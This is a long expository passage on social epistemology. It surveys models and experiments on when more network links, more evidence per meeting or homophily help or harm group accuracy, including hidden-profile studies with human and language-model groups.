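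Angere and Olsson cite findings from several disciplines, including social psychology and economics, that high density hurts groups in a wide range of cases. Their advice to researchers is the title of their paper, *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!* An agent that publishes late waits for strong evidence, so fewer of its verdicts are wrong. Publishing rarely gives its neighbours fewer chances to count the same verdict again. Olsson and Vallinder's results fit the advice to publish late, because extra links helped their agents when speakers had to be 99% certain before speaking.

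This advice would not suit the scientists in Zollman's model, who already count every result once. Publishing rarely would limit the spread of unlucky results only by withholding data, which would slow the group's learning just as a sparse network does. Agents in testimony models would do even better if they shared the evidence itself.

### When sharing has a price

In the models so far, agents follow a rule about what to share, and sharing costs them nothing. In *Optimal network structure for collective performance with strategic information sharing* (Wang, Civilini and colleagues, 2026), agents choose whether to share. Each agent draws a few balls from a box and estimates the proportion of each colour in the box. It can send its observations to all its neighbours, at a fixed cost per neighbour, or keep them to itself. Either way, it receives whatever its neighbours share. More accurate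 agents earn larger rewards. After each round, one agent copies a neighbour's strategy, and it is more likely to copy a successful neighbour.

If everyone shares, more links always help. With two equally common colours, one draw each and *k* neighbours per agent, the expected squared error, summed over the two colours, is

0.5 / (*k* + 1)

This is 0.5 for an agent alone, 0.1 with four neighbours and 0.056 with eight. The first few links bring most of the improvement, while the cost of sharing rises by the same amount with every link. In a dense network, agents that don't share their observations therefore avoid a large cost and still learn from others, so their strategy tends to spread.

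Wang and colleagues calculated the long-run error for all 21 possible connected networks of five agents. The complete network was the most accurate if everybody shared, but it also had the lowest rate of sharing. Agents in a line shared the most. The ring was the best overall, although it came first on neither measure. For very large random networks in which every agent has the same number of links, the best number is

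*k*\* = √( *Rs* / (*gc*) + 1 ) − 1

rounded to a whole number of at least 2. Here *R* sets the size of the reward, *s* is the number of balls each agent draws, *c* is the cost of sharing with one neighbour, and *g* is the probability that two random draws differ in colour. With two equally common colours, one draw and a cost of 1, a reward of 12 gives four links and a reward of 40 gives eight. As the cost approaches zero, the best number grows without limit. In smaller groups the best number is higher than the formula gives. It was about four in simulations with 50 agents and a reward of 3, for which the formula gives the minimum of two.

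The formula assumes that success has only a weak influence on which strategy agents copy. If it has no influence, the complete network is best again. The model also leaves out anything that might reward sharing directly, such as credit for a publication, so it probably overstates the problem for scientists. The model is more plausible for competing firms, which gain little from informing each other. Where it applies, reducing what agents lose by sharing would help more than removing links, because the group could then use a denser network.

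### Watching what others do

People often see what others choose but not why. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (Noguchi, Sato and colleagues, 2026) models agents who act one after another. Each has a private signal about which of two actions is right, sees the actions of some earlier agents, and reasons perfectly about what those actions reveal.

Their simplest example has three agents whose signals are each right 90% of the time. The third agent sees what both others did. The only question is whether the second should see what the first did:

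| | Second agent sees nobody | Second agent sees the first |
|---|---|---|
| First agent is right | 90% | 90% |
| Second agent is right | 90% | 90% |
| Third agent is right | 97.2% | 93.6% |

Without the extra link, each action reveals one signal, and the third agent can follow the majority of the three signals. Noguchi and colleagues assume that an agent with evenly balanced evidence takes the low action. With the link, if the first agent takes the low action, the second does too, whatever its own signal, so the third learns nothing from the second's action. The link doesn't help the second agent, and it makes the third wrong more than twice as often. If agents saw each other's signals instead of actions, the link would make no difference to the third agent.

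Extra links can also help if some signals are much stronger than others. Suppose one signal in five is conclusive and the rest are right only 60% of the time. If the second agent sees the first and does the opposite, its signal must have been conclusive, so the third agent can safely follow it. If the second agent hadn't seen the first, the third would see two conflicting actions and couldn't tell which to trust. The third agent is right 79.5% of the time with the extra link and 77.9% without it.

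Noguchi and colleagues prove that whenever the last agent sees everyone before it, any pattern of links among the earlier agents is best for some combination of signals and initial beliefs. It is therefore impossible to tell whether more links would help without knowing something about the signals. In their analysis, sparse networks tend to do better when ordinary signals are accurate and very strong ones are rare. These results depend on agents acting once, in a fixed order, and knowing exactly who has seen whom.

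### After the evidence changes

The right answer can also change. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* compares four networks by how quickly their 24 agents revise their view. The evidence favours the old phlogiston theory of combustion for 80 rounds, then favours the oxygen theory. Four agents see the new evidence clearly, and the other twenty see it only weakly. All of them share their support for each theory and their beliefs within it.

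The twenty poorly informed agents came to support oxygen fastest on the complete network and on a wheel whose hub was one of the four well-informed agents. They took longer on a network of two tight communities joined by only seven links, with the well-informed agents in the smaller community. On the ring, their support for oxygen was still rising when the simulation ended after 600 rounds. The wheel has far fewer links than the complete network, so speed depends on who has the links as well as how many there are. A wheel with a poorly informed agent at its hub might have been much slower.

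Dense networks do badly in another model of change. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2024) shows that if the world changes fast enough, a network with only strong links, through which agents learn quickly from each other, does little better than random choice in the long run. Networks that also contain weak links can do better. When all links are strong, the agents soon all take the action that currently looks best, and then they are slow to notice that another has become better. In the combustion model, rapid agreement does no harm because agents keep receiving evidence on both theories whichever they favour. The two results are compatible. As in the four researchers' case, the difference depends on whether agents who agree still find out about the alternative.

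| Mechanism | Condition | Effect of more links |
|---|---|---|
| Agents stop testing the better option | Evidence comes only from the option agents choose, and the problem is hard | Faster but less accurate |
| Agents settle on an option, but bad luck rarely misleads them | Options differ clearly, or the group or its studies are large | Faster, with little or no loss of accuracy |
| Agents count repeated verdicts as new evidence | Agents share verdicts without the evidence | Often less accurate, especially with clustering |
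| Agents stop sharing | Sharing costs something for each neighbour, and agents copy successful strategies | More accurate up to an intermediate number, then less |
| Actions stop revealing private signals | Agents see only actions, and signals are accurate but rarely conclusive | Less accurate |
| Actions against the majority reveal strong signals | Agents see only actions, and some signals are far stronger than others | More accurate |
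| News of changed evidence has to spread | Evidence arrives whatever agents believe | Faster revision, especially if well-informed agents have the links |
| Agents all switch to the same action and miss the next change | Evidence depends on what agents do, and the world changes fast | Little better than chance if all links are strong |

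## Can exchanging more evidence at each meeting make a group less accurate?

A group can also share more evidence without new links if its members tell each other more at each meeting. An agent's communication capacity is the number of items it can pass on in one meeting. NormAN's agents have a capacity of one. Stein, Cruz, Grossi and Testori varied this capacity in *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*. They found that a higher capacity usually made groups more accurate, but could make them less accurate when agents talked almost only to those who already agreed with them.

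### How the agents choose partners and evidence

The model has 100 agents and a claim that is always true. Each agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in the claim, then takes one reading from an instrument of known accuracy. The accuracies average 0.59, so a typical reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.59/0.41, or 1.44. It raises the agent's credence to 0.59 if it is right and lowers it to 0.41 if it is wrong. After this reading, about 41 of the 100 agents think the claim is more likely false than true.

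Each reading is weak evidence, but a group that pooled all hundred would nearly always find the truth. By a rough calculation, the pooled readings support a belief above 0.9 in the true claim in about 95% of runs and favour the false answer in only 1% or 2%.

In each meeting, a listener hears from one speaker, chosen much as in Mäs and Flache's model. The chance that listener *i* gets speaker *j* is proportional to

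(1 − |*pᵢ* − *pⱼ*|)ʰ

where *p* is an agent's belief and *h* is again the strength of homophily. The part in brackets is the similarity of the two agents. Suppose one possible speaker has a similarity of 0.9 to the listener and another has 0.3. At *h* = 1 the first is three times as likely as the second, and at *h* = 10, the highest value in the simulations, about 59,000 times.

A speaker with capacity *k* and belief *p* then sends its best *p* × *k* items for the claim and its best (1 − *p*) × *k* items against it, in whole numbers. At a belief of 0.8 and a capacity of 5, it sends four items for the claim and one against. Stein, Cruz and colleagues call this a form of good faith, because agents pass on some evidence against their own view, which NormAN's impact sharers never do. The listener then updates as a NormAN agent would.

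### What 70,000 runs showed

Stein, Cruz and colleagues ran 70 combinations of capacity and homophily 1,000 times each. Single runs at the extremes looked like this:

| | Low capacity | High capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Low homophily | Moderate accuracy, some spread of beliefs | Everyone converges on the truth |
| High homophily | Moderate accuracy, some spread of beliefs | Two camps at opposite extremes, and the lowest accuracy |

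To compare all the runs, they measured each agent's gain, which is how far it moved towards the truth as a share of how far it could have moved. An agent that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has a gain of 0.5. They then regressed the average gain on capacity, homophily and their interaction. The coefficients below are standardised, so a coefficient of 0.22 for capacity means that when capacity is one standard deviation higher, the average gain is 0.22 standard deviations higher. The last column adds the first and third coefficients.

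| | Capacity | Homophily | Interaction | Effect of capacity when homophily is one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | +0.22 | −0.34 | −0.16 | +0.06 |
| Agents who start right | +0.26 | −0.16 | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Agents who start wrong | +0.17 | −0.47 | −0.17 | 0.00 |

So capacity helps the population on average, even the agents who start out wrong. The negative interaction means that it helps less as homophily (*h*) rises. Assuming the values of *h* were evenly spread between 0 and 10, the effect of capacity turns negative at about *h* = 9 for the whole population and about *h* = 8 for those who start out wrong, but stays positive throughout that range for those who start out right.

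These estimates are linear, so they may miss a peak in the middle of the range. Stein, Cruz and colleagues write that moderate amounts of communication can bring large gains even when homophily is high, so the harm probably comes from capacities above a moderate level.

They also analysed individual agents and found that capacity seems to have no effect at that level, with a coefficient of −0.01. I would not conclude much from this number, because the same regression includes a large positive interaction (0.72) between capacity and an agent's initial belief.

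If the equation uses initial belief on its ordinary scale from 0 to 1, the −0.01 applies to an agent that starts certain of the false answer, and no agent starts with that belief. For an agent that starts at 0.41, the same equation gives about +0.29 at average homophily.

Even in the worst settings, the population as a whole usually gained something from talking, but whether this means it became more accurate depends on the measure. Suppose that half of the agents who start at 0.41 end up certain of the truth and half end up certain of the falsehood. Their average belief rises to 0.5, which counts as a gain of 0.15. But their average Brier score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, worsens from 0.35 to 0.50. The average Brier score for the whole population starts at about 0.24, so if everyone ends up certain and more than 24% are wrong, the group is less accurate by this measure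 than before anyone spoke.

### How like-minded partners and congenial evidence reinforce each other

At the start, the two sides are close together, and even strong homophily leaves some contact between them. This changes quickly as they move apart. If all 41 agents on the wrong side share one belief and all 59 on the right side share another, the chance that a listener on the wrong side hears from someone on the right side is:

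| Beliefs of the two sides | *h* = 0 | *h* = 1 | *h* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 and 0.59 | 60% | 55% | 17% |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 60% | 42% | 0.14% |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 60% | 23% | About 1 in 7 million |

Three average readings against the claim lower an agent's belief to 0.25, and six lower it to 0.10. With a capacity of ten items per meeting, an agent can collect that many in a meeting or two once agents with similar beliefs have gathered some. With a capacity of two, a speaker at 0.41 sends at most one item for the claim and one against it. Beliefs then drift more slowly, so the 17% of meetings between agents on opposite sides have more time to have an effect.

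As agents drift, they also share more selectively. An agent at 0.41 gives about four tenths of its capacity to evidence for the claim, and an agent at 0.10 gives one tenth. Listeners on the wrong side therefore meet fewer people who hold the missing evidence, and those people are less likely to pass it on. This makes the listeners more confident, which strengthens both effects.

The same process helps agents who start with the correct belief, because the evidence they collect from each other happens to support it. Higher capacity therefore widened the gap in average gain between the two sides, especially when homophily was high.

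### Which of the two does the damage?

At *h* = 0, speakers still choose evidence that fits their beliefs, yet everyone reaches the truth when capacity is high. Choosing evidence this way is therefore not enough on its own to cause the harm. The simulations don't show whether choosing like-minded partners would be enough on its own, because speakers choose evidence that fits their beliefs in all of them.

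The robustness checks don't close this gap, because none of them removes speakers' preference for evidence that supports their own view. In one check, agents broadcast to several listeners at once. In another, they shared only evidence for their own side. In a third, they had group identities and were more likely to reject information from the other group. The results stayed mostly the same in all three. The second check suggests that the good-faith items against a speaker's own view make little difference to the pattern. The third shows that another barrier between groups can replace homophily.

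A run in which speakers passed on random items would do that. It might matter because beliefs become extreme much faster than the mix of evidence behind them. An agent with four average readings for the claim and twelve against has a belief of only 0.05, though a quarter of its evidence supports the claim. Even with a capacity of 16, enough to send everything, it sends all twelve items against the claim and just one of the four in favour. An undecided listener with no other evidence would end up at 0.02, instead of the 0.05 it would reach with all sixteen items.

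So even when exchange is "unlimited" in this model, an agent that is nearly certain of its view withholds most of the evidence against it.

If two camps still formed when speakers chose what to share at random, partner choice alone would be enough to cause the harm; otherwise, the harm would also require selective sharing. Random choice would probably reduce the damage without removing it at *h* = 10, since the agents on the wrong side begin with wrong readings and would mostly exchange those at first. But any correct reading that reached them would be as likely to be passed on as any other. Another useful test would have speakers send their most accurate items regardless of side, because random choice also removes the preference for accuracy.

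In *An Argument Communication Model of Polarization and Ideological Alignment* (2018), a tendency to exchange arguments with like-minded others is enough to cause polarization. Mäs and Flache's speakers also pick arguments at random, and homophily polarizes them only because they forget arguments. Bayesian agents who remember everything they hear are harder to polarize, so neither result fully answers the question.

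The results also depend on the quality of the evidence. When Stein, Cruz and colleagues gave agents more accurate instruments, the results became weaker, because fewer agents started out wrong and they had fewer pieces of misleading evidence to share.

### When homophily only slows a group down

Homophily does less lasting damage among agents who average their opinions. Golub and Jackson (2011), in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, studied networks in which agents have fixed types, such as age or profession, and link more often to their own type. For two groups of equal size, homophily *H* is the share of an agent's links that go to its own group minus the share that go to the other. In a large population of *n* agents, the time to reach consensus is roughly

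log(*n*) / log(1/*H*)

and the formula is accurate to within a factor of two. With 100 agents, it gives about 7 rounds if three quarters of links stay within the group, and about 21 if nine tenths do.

Adding links doesn't help if the network already has enough of them. An agent with nine friends in its own group and one outside takes a tenth of its new opinion from outside, and it still takes a tenth if both numbers double. By contrast, extra links speed up the spread of news that agents simply broadcast, and homophily has no effect on it.

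Averaging can still make a homophilous population vote incorrectly for a while. Suppose 28 of the 60 members of a majority group have a correct signal, and so do 32 of the 40 members of a minority. If everyone votes at once, the correct answer wins by 60 to 40. If they first average within their own groups, everyone in the majority ends up below one half and votes for the wrong answer, which wins by 60 to 40. After enough contact between the groups, everyone's average is near 0.6 and they vote correctly. Golub and Jackson show that a correct vote takes longer to reach when homophily is stronger.

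In their model the wait ends because an agent gives the same weight to outsiders however far apart the groups' opinions are, and each round of averaging brings those opinions closer. In the model by Stein, Cruz and colleagues, similarity depends on current beliefs, so the two sides lose contact when they most need each other's evidence.

Slower agreement can even be useful. *Reconciling Epistemic and Identity Diversity* (Stein, 2025) simulates teams whose members talk more to those who share their identity. Some facts are known to a whole subgroup and others to a single person, and the team needs to combine them to find the best option. Homophily led to better decisions because the subgroups disagreed for longer, which gave crucial facts more time to come out. As in Golub and Jackson's model, identities stay fixed while opinions change.

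More contacts can also offset the harm homophily does to learning. In Aybas and Jackson (2026), *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily*, people decide whether to take a risky step, such as going to university, after seeing how it turned out for their friends. Friends from one's own group are more informative because they face similar costs, but if the whole group avoids the risk, they provide no outcomes to learn from. If 10% of one's own group and 50% of the other group have taken the step, and nine in ten friends come from one's own group, a person with two friends has a 26% chance of knowing anyone who has taken it. With twenty friends the chance is 95%, and the benefit of learning from similar people can then outweigh the loss from seeing fewer examples. Aybas and Jackson find that homophily hampers learning in sparse networks and improves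 it in sufficiently dense ones.

Homophily did more harm when agents could share more evidence at each meeting, but less when they had more friends. These findings are compatible because a new friend may have had different experiences, while talking longer with the same like-minded person mostly brings more of the same evidence.

### From ideal agents to social media

Stein, Cruz and colleagues argue that if free exchange can do harm among honest agents who process information perfectly, it is prudent to assume that it can among people too. They conclude that designers of social media should carefully consider limits on the flow of information. In the University of Groningen's *How a Free Flow of Information Can Amplify Incorrect Ideas* (2026), Grossi adds that the real-world effects may be even more severe.

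The simulations refute the idea that more sharing must always help, since one counterexample is enough. The argument that the problem would be "more severe" among people is weaker. The agents are ideal in how they update on an item, but not in whom they listen to or what they pass on, and like Schöppl's scientists, they don't consider why they are hearing it. Human limitations also don't always make things worse. People skim and lose interest, so they take in less at each meeting, which in this model protects the group when homophily is high.

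Whether extra capacity helps depends partly on how strong homophily is. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* that politically like-minded sources supplied most of what American adults saw on Facebook in 2020. For the median user the share was just over half, according to an interview in Niskanen Center's *Are Claims That Social Media Polarizes Us Overblown*. In the table above, with the two sides at 0.25 and 0.75, listeners on the wrong side hear from their own side 58% of the time at *h* = 1 and 99.9% of the time at *h* = 10. The median user seems much closer to the *h* = 1 case, where extra capacity helps. The comparison is rough, because political leaning is not the same as belief about a particular fact, the remaining content need not come from the other side, and some users have far more one-sided feeds than the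 median.

The coefficients also suggest a different remedy, which is for platforms to show people more evidence from outside their own camp. Homophily had a larger effect than capacity, and the best results came from low homophily combined with high capacity. At average levels of homophily, a cap on how much people can tell each other would make the population less accurate.

There is a separate case for limiting how far messages travel. *Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2018) models messages that can change each time someone relays them. If each relay has a 10% chance of reversing a message, the message is correct 90% of the time after one relay, 66% after five and 55% after ten. When people are unsure how often messages change in each direction, they can learn nothing from very long chains. Capping the number of relays then helps. Capping how many people a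 user can forward a message to also helps, because a larger share of the messages people receive will have been relayed only a few times. WhatsApp introduced a forwarding cap of this second kind to curb false information. It does not limit how much evidence two people can share with each other.

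## Do real groups pool evidence as the models suggest?

Real groups often fail to combine what their members know, and some of their failures resemble those in the simulations. But people may also keep a view they have already formed even after hearing all the evidence against it, which NormAN's agents never do.

### A student election with scattered facts

Much of the evidence comes from hidden profiles, group tasks in which members can identify the best answer only by combining facts that each holds alone. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the method. Groups of four students had to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes, which other students had rated as positive, neutral or negative. Candidate A was the best, with eight positive attributes and four negative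 ones, while B and C each had four of both.

In some groups, every member read all 48 facts. In the others, each member read 30, of which 24 were the same for the whole group and six were unique to that member. Stasser and Titus scattered the facts so that each member would get a poor impression of A and, in one version, a good impression of B:

| | A's full profile | What each member read about A | B's full profile | What each member read about B |
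|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Neutral | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Negative | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Each member had a different pair of positive facts about A, so the group could have assembled the whole case for A if everyone had mentioned their pair. The instructions even warned students that other members might know things they didn't. In another version, Stasser and Titus distributed the facts so that two members favoured B and two favoured C, because they expected disagreement to make the discussion more thorough.

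| Facts before discussion | Members who preferred A before | Members who preferred A after | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has all the facts | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Scattered, members lean towards B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Scattered, members split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Overall, 18% of the groups with scattered facts chose A. Discussion helped the fully informed groups but left members of the other groups slightly less likely to prefer A than before.

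The seven groups that chose A despite the scattered facts all included at least two members who preferred A from the start. If a quarter of students prefer A and groups form at random, about 26% of groups of four will have two or more such members. That is close to the 24% of groups that chose A when members leaned towards B, so the discussion seems to have contributed almost nothing.

Stasser and Titus call A "best" only because the group's combined information favours A, whether or not A would have made a good president. Choosing A therefore corresponds to reaching the optimal posterior in the models.

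Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when facts were scattered than when everyone had all of them. If this figure is an odds ratio, as is usual in a meta-analysis of yes-or-no outcomes, and 80% of fully informed groups solve a task, only 33% of groups with scattered facts would solve it. The odds ratio in the student election was much larger, at about 22. A later meta-analysis, *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect*, covers only nine studies by its own authors and focuses on individuals' decisions, so it doesn't update the overall figure.

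Discussion can help more than it did in the student election. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave human groups three hidden-profile tasks as a comparison for language models. People's accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterwards, about half of the way to the 60.4% achieved by people who had all the facts from the start.

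### Chance alone favours what everyone knows

Part of the failure needs no bias at all. Suppose that each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p*, whatever the others do. If *n* members know the fact, then

chance that it comes up = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.3, a fact that all four members know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time.

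| Chance that a member mentions a known fact | Fact that all four members know | Fact that one member knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 10% |
| 30% | 76% | 30% |
| 60% | 97% | 60% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 90% |

The gap nearly closes when members say almost everything they know, so it affects short discussions most. It also grows with group size. In a group of eight, with *p* still at 0.3, a fact that everyone knows comes up 94% of the time, but a fact that only one member knows still comes up 30% of the time. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports a similar pattern in experiments, where larger groups typically talked for longer and spent a greater share of the discussion on shared facts, but did not necessarily make better decisions.

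NormAN's random rule has the same weakness under a deadline. If members of a student-election group picked what to say at random, the first message would have an 80% chance of being a fact everyone already knew, because 24 of each member's 30 facts are common to the group. These 24 are only half of the group's 48 facts. By a rough calculation, after 40 messages the group would have heard about 71% of the shared facts and 26% of the unshared ones.

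Real groups can share about this little. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had groups of three choose between three candidates for a faculty job in an online chat. All three members knew the same four facts about each candidate, and each member knew two more that the others didn't. The 46 groups that talked without help mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate, or 28%. All three members chose that candidate in 32.6% of these groups.

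The formula doesn't explain why people mention so few of the facts they know. It also assumes that members speak independently, which is unrealistic if one person's remark prompts someone else's or makes it unnecessary.

### Facts that fit the first choice

Stasser and Titus proposed a second bias, in which members mainly mention facts that support the candidate they currently prefer, because such facts come to mind more easily and people expect each other to argue for their own preference. This bias resembles the impact rule. If all four members favoured B and followed that rule, each would send a point that the others already knew, and the exchange would end before anyone learned anything.

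The student election can't separate this preference from the effect of chance, because the facts that everyone knew were also the facts that supported B. Suppose that members have a 40% chance of mentioning a fact for their own side and a 10% chance of mentioning one against it. For a group of four who all favour B, the formula then gives:

| Fact | Comes up if members mention any fact 30% of the time | Comes up if members prefer facts for their own side |
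|---|---|---|
| All four know it, and it supports B | 76% | 87% |
| All four know it, and it counts against B | 76% | 34% |
| One member knows it, and it supports B | 30% | 40% |
| One member knows it, and it counts against B | 30% | 10% |

In the student-election groups that leaned towards B, nearly all the facts relevant to choosing between A and B belong in the top and bottom rows. Both explanations predict that groups will discuss top-row facts much more than bottom-row facts. Facts in the middle rows would distinguish the two explanations, but an experimenter has to create such facts deliberately.

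Stasser and Titus also measured what students remembered, but not what they said during discussion. After discussion, members of groups with scattered facts remembered more of the winner's strengths, though most of them had read about these strengths beforehand. This suggests that the discussion largely repeated the case for the favourite, but it doesn't show whether members held other facts back or never got to them.

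Different goals are probably not the main reason groups choose the worse option. In the model by Stein, Romeijn and Mäs, advocates and diplomats could disagree because different options were best for different members. But *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which all members were given the same preferences and were paid for good choices, and groups still chose the worse option most of the time.

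Disagreement may help more than the student election suggested. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 135 groups of three worked on a hiring decision. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate, while groups that started with different favourites did better. Stasser and Titus had only 17 split groups, so they could easily have missed such a benefit.

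### Hearing all the evidence may not be enough

Agents in NormAN reach the optimal posterior as soon as they have all the evidence, but people don't always change their minds so easily. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) found that people rate information more highly when it fits their first choice, and that this helps explain why they stay with a wrong one.

Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, tested how much forming an early preference harms people's decisions when there is no discussion. They split the facts about three candidates for a professorship into three lists, each making the wrong candidate look best. Some people read one list, stated a preference and then received the other two. Others received all three lists at once. For comparison, groups of three discussed the same candidates.

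| Procedure | Share who chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| One list, then a preference, then the other two lists | 25% of 16 people |
| All three lists before any choice | 78% of 18 people |
| A single list with all the facts | 87% of 15 people |
| Group discussion, each member with one of the three lists | 7% of 15 groups |
| Group discussion, each member with all the facts | 100% of 5 groups |

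The people in the top two rows had the same information when they made their final choice, so a NormAN agent would choose the same candidate in both cases. But people who had already committed to a candidate did much worse. Labelling may explain part of the difference. When people had to state a preference, the first list was labelled "your information", and people tend to trust their own information more.

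Another experiment by Faulmüller and colleagues tested whether people stay with a wrong choice because others confirm the facts behind it. Participants read an invented discussion that contained all the facts. The other speakers confirmed facts that supported the participant's first choice in one version and a different candidate in the other. In each version, 58% of participants kept their first choice, so they didn't need this confirmation to stay with it.

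Faulmüller and colleagues then calculated how groups would do if they exchanged every fact perfectly but each member still had only a 25% chance of getting the answer right. If groups decide by majority, two of the three members have to be right:

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 16%

If instead a single correct member can always persuade the others, the group succeeds unless all three are wrong:

1 − 0.75³ = 58%

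The real groups succeeded 7% of the time. A majority vote among stubborn members could therefore explain most of their failure, even with perfect sharing. If correct members were always persuasive, much of the failure would have to come from the discussion. The calculation doesn't show which of these is closer to what happened. The 25% figure is also based on just four of 16 people.

These results give some support to models with myside bias, such as the one by Baccini and colleagues, in which an agent overrates arguments for its current view. They don't support the exact formula, because the experiments measured choices and ratings of facts, not likelihood ratios.

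Researchers have also tested groups of language models, where they know exactly which facts each member has. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, had groups of agents running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash discuss 65 hidden-profile tasks. The agents stated only 1.7% of their private facts in full, and the majority vote was right 24.6% of the time, compared with 89.7% when the model had every fact. The 1.7% is probably too low, because it comes from matching text and can miss paraphrases. The instructions also asked for messages of one or two sentences. When Li and colleagues made agents disclose everything in the first round of 18 such tasks, accuracy for GPT-4.1 rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Unlike many of Faulmüller and colleagues' students, these agents could use the evidence once they had it.

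### What people choose to repeat

Nobody has established a rule for how people share evidence that is as precise as the random, recency or impact rule. Hidden-profile experiments suggest that the chance of mentioning a fact depends at least on whether it supports the speaker's view and how others respond to it. Faulmüller and colleagues describe earlier research on "social validation", which occurs when people learn that others have the same information. Validation encourages groups to repeat shared facts and makes those facts seem more accurate and relevant.

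The recency rule reproduces some of this repetition, because an item that an agent hears again returns to the top of its list. But NormAN's agents never count a repeated item as new evidence. People may, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of their failure on these tasks to not correcting for repetition. In Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment, however, people who received three overlapping lists did nearly as well as those who read each fact once (78% and 87%), though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect of repetition. Hearing several colleagues confirm a point might also be more persuasive than seeing it on several lists.

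Group decisions seem to depend most on whether unshared facts come out at all. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had received a nomination for a teaching award. Discussions focused on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information discussed affected the quality of the decision. This fits NormAN, where only new items change beliefs.

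Córdova and colleagues' results are less clear. They gave some groups a language model that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and questioned early agreement. The model was not told which candidate was best. Members mentioned 1.7 private facts about the best candidate without the model and 2.3 when it addressed the whole group. When it wrote to each member separately, they mentioned 1.9, which was not a statistically significant increase. Yet accuracy was 56.5% with either version, compared with 32.6% without the model. The groups may have made better use of the facts they had. But a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and the model also made unanimous votes more common, so some of the improvement may reflect more agreement rather than better individual judgement.

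The structure of a network can affect what people share as well as how far it spreads. Priniski, Linford and colleagues (2026), in *Network structure shapes consensus dynamics through individual decisions*, had participants read the same text about the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster and then exchange hashtags about it for 40 rounds. Some groups were fully connected, while in others each person could interact only with four neighbours. Hashtags focused more on the disaster's causes in the fully connected groups and more on its effects in the sparser ones. Since everyone had read the same text, the difference came from what they chose to share.

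In NormAN, the modeller sets the sharing rule separately from the network. Priniski and colleagues' results suggest that the two may not be separate in real groups, because people's sharing habits can change with their contacts. Their experiment also shows how one could measure a sharing rule, by recording whether people repeated their own last response, copied their partner's, returned to an earlier one or tried something new. Copying the partner's last response is close to the recency rule. People who exchanged hashtags kept trying new responses for longer than people who had to agree on a name for a face in a comparison game.

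However, participants earned points for matching their partners, whether or not a hashtag was accurate or informative. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how groups settle on a common description than of how they find the truth.

### Why experiments on estimates disagree

Other experiments let people see each other's answers but not their reasons. These experiments test models of opinion sharing more directly than they test NormAN. Participants usually give numerical answers, so researchers can measure exactly how much each person's answer changes.

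In 2011 Lorenz and three colleagues asked 144 students to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as its population density, five times in a row. Between estimates, some students saw the average of the other group members' answers, some saw all the answers, and some saw none. When students saw other answers, their estimates became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group's average did not reliably become more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds.

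In 2017, however, Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that the average answer in online groups became more accurate when each person saw the answers of a few others and everyone was equally connected. When one person was visible to everyone, the group moved towards that person's answer and could become less accurate. In 2019 Becker, Porter and Centola tested groups made up only of Democrats or only of Republicans, using factual questions that the two parties tend to answer differently. Seeing one another's answers made people more accurate even in these groups, and brought the two parties' answers closer together.

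An invented example shows how these findings can fit together. Four people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and their first answers are 60, 90, 110 and 180. In each row below, those who revise their answers move halfway towards what they see:

| What happens | New answers, in the same order | Error of the average | Average error of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 60, 90, 110, 180 | 10 | 35 |
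| Everyone moves towards the group's average | 85, 100, 110, 145 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Only the two least accurate people move towards the average | 85, 90, 110, 145 | 7.5 | 20 |
| The others see only the person at 180, who sees their average | 120, 135, 145, 133 | 33 | 33 |
| The others see only the person at 90, who sees their average | 75, 103, 100, 135 | 3 | 16 |

When everyone moves towards the average, the group's average stays at 110, but individuals become twice as accurate. Lorenz and colleagues looked mainly at whether the group's average improved and whether the range of answers still contained the truth, and less diversity brought little benefit on those measures. But by the diversity prediction theorem, if the average is no less accurate and the answers are closer together, the average squared error of individuals must fall. Social influence can therefore improve individuals' estimates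 even when it doesn't improve the group's average.

Becker and colleagues found in their experiments that people whose answers were further from the truth tended to revise them more, as in the third row, and they use this to explain why the group's average improved. More accurate people had more influence as a result, even though nobody knew who they were. If accurate people had been more willing to revise their answers than inaccurate ones, social influence would have made the average worse.

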